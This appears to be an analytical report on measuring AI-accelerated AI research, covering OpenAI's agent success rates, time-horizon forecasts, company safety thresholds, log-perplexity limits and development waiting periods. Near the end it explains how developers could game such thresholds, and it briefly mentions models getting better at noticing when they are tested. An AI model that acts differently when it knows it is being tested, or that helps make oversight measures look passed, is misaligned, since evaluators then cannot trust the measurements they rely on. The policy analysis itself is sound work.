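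Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. AI could learn to do the remaining occupations within a year or two if AI systems quickly build better AI researchers, but this could take decades if progress is still limited by computing power, data and experience in each field. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey on this point, which asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Forecasters who disagree about when AI will reach a test result can use a question of this form to compare their views on what the result would mean.

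### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

Data from inside AI companies can test the trend extrapolations sooner. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
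|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

Rates also varied between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Delegating more monitoring and less programming would have raised the average without any improvement in the agents.

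That effect could also work in the opposite direction, because people trust agents with harder and vaguer assignments as they improve, which lowers the measured success rate. Without a fixed set of tasks, outsiders can't tell which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of old assignments.

According to The Rundown AI, the rates in OpenAI's September charts excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures can't be treated as a single trend.

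### Naam's case against the charts

Naam bases his case on OpenAI's monthly data and a similar single-period chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. From these he estimates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

He compares these horizons with what the benchmark trend would predict. Counting five ECI points as one doubling of the 80% horizon gives a rough figure even for models METR has never tested. By this rule, the horizons should be roughly six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as he found. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long as the measured ones. Todd had extended Anthropic's own index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to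 40 hours.

Naam's second claim matters more for forecasts. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or the METR trend predicts, so the gap between charts and reality is widening.

#### Level and rate

A constant 33-fold gap would push the forecast dates back by only about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each, but a gap that keeps growing could push them back by decades.

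OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the growth without fitting a curve. By October, agents succeeded 35% of the time on four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could handle at success rates in that range therefore more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting METR's S-shaped curve gives an estimate for other success rates. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw the curve through both success rates for each month:

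| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at close to the benchmark rate, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so both sides can find support in the same data. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. The October value matches Naam's partly by chance, since he used more of the data and then adjusted it.

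The choice between requiring a 50% and an 80% success rate matters in practice. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's suite would leave plenty of room to measure the best models if the standard were 80% or 95%. The higher standard is the relevant one for work that nobody checks, but a researcher who can quickly spot a failure and start again may get a lot of use from an agent that succeeds half the time.

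An 80% horizon is also more sensitive to flawed tasks than a 50% horizon. Suppose one task in ten is impossible because the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken. An agent then has to complete 89% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% overall. With October's curve, this makes the measured 80% horizon about 2.8 times too short, but the 50% horizon only 1.4 times too short. As agents improve, the impossible tasks make up more of their remaining failures, so the 80% horizon can stall even if they keep improving on the rest. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he reports that other assumptions don't change his overall conclusions much. But outsiders don't know how many of the tasks were impossible.

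#### Different people, different standards

Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's task times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the code, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, that difference alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

Another part comes from METR's automatic scoring, which is more lenient than a colleague's review. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents seemed to have finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. The difference between automatic scoring and a colleague's review supports Naam, because a forecast about replacing researchers has to be judged by the stricter standard.

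*AI 2027* accounts for horizons being longer on METR's tasks than in real work. That is one reason it requires a horizon of a year or more for an automated coder, although few programming assignments take that long. Extrapolating from Naam's 16 minutes to a year would therefore count some of the difficulty of real work twice. That extrapolation still shows how much the date depends on the growth rate. The horizon would need to double 12.9 times, which would take until early 2031 at four months per doubling and until about 2046 at 19 months.

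In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart against a critic who had predicted very short timelines by extrapolating METR's time horizons and the ECI. He adds that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators. But forecasters underestimated AI most on revenue in 2025, so those indicators don't clearly favour his side.

### What the agents are worth to researchers

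Success rates may not be the best measure of how much agents help. Agent use at OpenAI has grown far faster than the success rate. In September, OpenAI (2026) reported that its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August, at customer prices. By October the median was $2,400. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, so one failure need not hold up the rest of their work.

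People still supplied most of the ideas. According to iXBT, researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on pre-training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with important insights. Another thought he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

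OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them (1 / 0.6). Anthropic's staff estimated in METR's polls that they were 12 times as productive. By the same reasoning, people who believed that figure should be willing to give up 92% of their team's headcount.

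The companies, models and questions differ, and both answers are guesses. Asking people about a trade may still produce more careful answers than asking for a multiplier, because they have to think about what they would lose. The gap between the answers changes the forecasts a lot. Kokotajlo's uplift formula, with his five-month doubling time and required uplift of 20, gives a wait of 24 months from an uplift of 1.7 and 4 months from an uplift of 12. Counting from October 2026, the automated coder would arrive in autumn 2028 with the lower uplift and in early 2027 with the higher one.

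## Using the measurements to set safety thresholds and limits

If the pace of AI progress can change within a year, and experts can't agree where it leads, governments and companies have reason to decide in advance which measurements would make them act. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, took an early step towards this by proposing that governments track AI progress themselves, as they do inflation and road traffic. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. A government could also compare two fields it monitored and, for example, act to correct the balance if AI tools for attacking computers were improving faster than tools for defending them.

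Whittlestone and Clark expected public data, such as research papers, benchmark scores and tests of commercial products, to be enough. They did not want governments to see more of a company's information than an ordinary customer could. That now looks like a mistake, because the strongest evidence of an acceleration in 2026 came from unreleased models that no customer could test.

They also predicted that if governments ignored the proposal, companies would increasingly know things that governments didn't, and would pay for measurements that suited their own interests. The first prediction has largely come true in the United States, where most details about AI and its risks come from the companies, according to KSL. The second has been less accurate, since donors fund METR and the British government runs its own testing institute. But METR still depends on companies for access to internal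 data and permission to publish it.

### Thresholds based on speed

Many AI companies have safety policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra precautions. Most thresholds concern a particular danger, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated AI research is different because it could worsen many kinds of harm, including loss of control over AI, rather than lead to one in particular. Some companies therefore base this threshold partly on how fast models improve, since faster improvement leaves people less time to test one model before it helps to build the next.

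Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up, and automated research is a plausible cause of the increase. A doubling that came only from hiring or buying more chips would therefore not count.

The conditions can be read in more than one way. METR's estimates, a rough doubling with about 80% of the increase due to AI, would satisfy both. But if AI alone has to double the pace, the same estimates are too low, because AI's own effect is only a factor of 1.7 or 1.8. The result also depends on the baseline, because METR compared recent progress with a period when researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made progress 1.1 times as fast, speeding it up by a further factor of 1.9 would make it 2.1 times as fast as without AI.

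OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its highest threshold at fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a gain equal to a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a threshold for AI progress that is "substantially" faster than historical rates because of AI, but gives no number. For a company whose models had been gaining 14 ECI points a year, the speed conditions would be:

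| Company | Required speed | In ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2× the rate before AI sped up research | 28 |
| OpenAI (highest level) | 5× the rate of 2024 | 70 |
| Google DeepMind | substantially above historical rates | not specified |

The same model could therefore trigger one company's precautions but not another's. Anterola and colleagues worry that this leads to a race to the bottom, since a company with strict thresholds comes under pressure to match competitors with looser ones. They propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with each company free to set stricter limits.

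### Deciding whether a model breaks the trend

For automated research, an evaluator can choose a measure of AI progress, work out its baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend.

The ECI could serve as the measure. The baseline must then cover a fixed period, because a moving baseline can hide an acceleration. If progress gets 40% faster every year, an evaluator who compares each year only with the one before will never see a doubling, even though the pace nearly doubles every two years.

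The last step takes time. Epoch AI's band for the next record model extended about 4 points above the trend line. If a company's rate doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, its models would take about three and a half months to rise above that band. If the rate rose to 1.5 times the old one, they would take about seven months. An evaluator who reacts to a single early model saves some of that time but risks a false alarm. For example, Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold of 2 with only one of Anthropic's two break dates.

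The verdict also depends on whose trend forms the baseline. Take two imaginary companies in an industry whose best models gain 14 points a year:

| | Earlier rate | Current rate | Compared with its own trend | Compared with the industry's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10 | 20 | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| Company B | 28 | 28 | 1.0× | 2.0× |

An industry baseline would miss that Company A has doubled its pace, and would raise a false alarm about Company B, which has been catching up at a constant rate. METR's estimates also vary with the developers included. The estimate for Anthropic's models alone is 1.9 times, close enough to 2 to leave in doubt whether the threshold has been reached, while the estimate for all developers is 1.4 times, which is clearly below it.

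For a rule about whether AI is speeding up a company's research, the company's own trend is the better baseline because differences between companies affect it less. However, a company whose research was slow in the past would cross the threshold more easily than one that was always fast. Publishing both comparisons would at least let outsiders see when the choice of baseline determines whether a company crosses the threshold.

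### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

The first serious test of such a threshold began when Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that the speedup from AI was still below a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before. In its November review, METR accepted that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast from biological anchors appeared earlier, now works at METR. In a comment quoted by thezvi, she said that, as she read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

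METR had raised a related problem in its review of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. METR also asked for leading indicators that would show a change before finished models did.

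Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's November review. It had previously told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Yet the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. This awkward result comes from combining a rule about individual models with a rule about the speed of progress across a series of models.

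Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had judged in August that it had already done so, those precautions would have been due about three months sooner. The threshold could be useful even though the risk was low at the time, because an early warning has to come before the danger.

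The case also shows that a yes-or-no rule works poorly when the measurement is uncertain. No available method could distinguish the factor of 1.97 in Anthropic's private report from 2. If the uncertainty in METR's later estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was more than a third. A company could instead agree to act once that chance reached, say, 20%. It would then take precautions earlier and have less reason to argue about small differences in the estimate.

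Outside reviews are also slow compared with the pace of AI progress. METR's verdict on the July models came out 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace, Anthropic could have made progress in that time that used to take more than seven months. Brinsa argues that oversight has to happen in this interval, while a company is already using a model the public doesn't know about.

### Log-perplexity as a shared measure

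Thresholds based on a company's own speed are hard to compare, and benchmarks wear out. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity instead. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens

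log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that number, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99, so its perplexity is e^0.99, or 2.7. On average it was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.7 equally likely tokens. The test text is OpenAI's internal program code.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token (geometric mean) |
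|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model behind recent mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that these seemingly small differences go with large changes in ability. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and it began to get important results when it moved to a model at about 0.76. He expects more unforeseen abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, along with models that are better at noticing when people are testing them. He also thinks AI could start to produce many fundamental ideas for pre-training as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics.

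Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they have met a specific safety goal. His example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. More limits would follow. A METR employee known as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, preferred this approach to a limit on training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

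#### Different texts and different tokens

Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different test texts and training data, which makes their figures hard to compare. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte program into 300 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 250 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.96 per token. Both totals are 240 (300 × 0.80 and 250 × 0.96), so the models predict the program equally well, but the first appears much better because its per-token figure is lower.

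Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes removes this problem:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models score about 0.35. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested this measure when his company published its own figure. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test text.

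Other companies don't have that access, and a model trained on the test text can score well from memory. An independent body could keep a shared test text secret and run the tests itself. Until then, as thezvi argues, each company could publish how its own models have changed over time.

#### Later training

A more serious weakness is that log-perplexity describes the model before reinforcement learning and other later training. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. thezvi found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's published chart, though they were released almost three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 is 27 points ahead, which is about two years of progress at the current rate.

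If developers had agreed in 2023 not to build models with log-perplexity more than slightly below GPT-4's, they could still have made nearly all of that progress. A limit on log-perplexity would therefore need to be paired with a limit on a measure of the finished model, such as the ECI or performance on research tasks.

#### The unknown floor

Nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach on OpenAI's code. Pachocki warns that as models approach this minimum, smaller reductions in log-perplexity will correspond to larger increases in ability.

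The scaling law behind Epoch AI's Direct Approach gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the floor is E, then going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the next window, multiplies the effective compute needed by

((0.76 − E) / (0.69 − E))^6.5

| Assumed floor | Share of the avoidable error removed | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 3× |
| 0.5 | 27% | 8× |
| 0.6 | 44% | 42× |

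If effective compute grows 13× a year, developers would reach the limit in about 5, 10 or 17 months. These times are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from general text rather than code. They still show that the same limit could be one model away or several, and nobody can tell which from the log-perplexity figures alone.

#### A possible artefact

OpenAI's chart is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then falls steeply in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the measurement produced this shape. Thezvi doubts it but considers it possible, partly because the test text is small.

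A small sample matters less than it might seem, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually easy sample would help them all. A change in tokens could distort the comparison more. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the newer method used 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 on the new scale. The chart would then understate progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more sudden. The change in tokens would not explain a fall between two models that use the same ones. The remaining possibility is that newer models simply trained on more code like OpenAI's, and a company could test this by repeating the measurement on ordinary prose.

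Even an accurate chart doesn't prove that lower log-perplexity caused the mathematical results, because, as Thezvi points out, everything about these models has been improving at once. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which value. There is no evidence that models become dangerous at 0.70, so a limit there would mark the edge of what developers have experience with.

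### When companies are judged by the measure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. AI companies have mostly wanted their scores to look good. A safety limit reverses this incentive, since a company near the limit would want its model to seem weaker or its progress slower.

Pachocki supports log-perplexity partly by noting that research teams have worked hard to lower it for years and that it still correlates with general ability. This is good evidence that the correlation survives attempts to lower log-perplexity, but it doesn't show what happens when developers try to keep it high. Nobody has yet had a reason to do that while making a model more capable, and there are easy ways to do it. A company could move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, train on less text that resembles the test, or choose tokens that each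 cover more text, as in the example above.

A company that picks its own index, baseline and break date for a speed threshold can often find a combination that gives a ratio below 2. It can also change the rule or drop a risk category. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, though he would rather they honoured it. Anthropic's earlier policy recognised that AI could pose serious cyber risks but postponed setting a threshold for them. According to Anterola and colleagues, the February 2026 version removed the category without setting one.

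The best protection is to take these choices away from the company. An outside evaluator could fix the index and the baseline period before the next model exists, run the tests and publish the result with its uncertainty. Using several measures also helps, because a company that moved compute away from pre-training would appear to progress more slowly on log-perplexity, but the shift would show up in tests of the finished model.

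### Limiting the pace directly

Another approach is to slow AI development with a waiting period, which doesn't require measuring its speed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

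If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day waiting period allows at most about four generations a year, however fast AI becomes at research, and a 60-day period allows about six. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow 26, so it would limit only an extremely fast process. Research can also continue during the wait, because people and older models can keep working. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier, which again requires choosing an index.

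Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, too little for outsiders to confirm from public scores.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei does not say how to keep regulators in check, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. The same objection applies to the shared thresholds of Anterola and colleagues once an agency enforces them. The 90-day waits could also reduce the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Two waits would use up a six-month lead if they stopped all progress and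 Chinese developers did not wait. The real loss would be smaller, since other research would continue, but it would grow with every generation.
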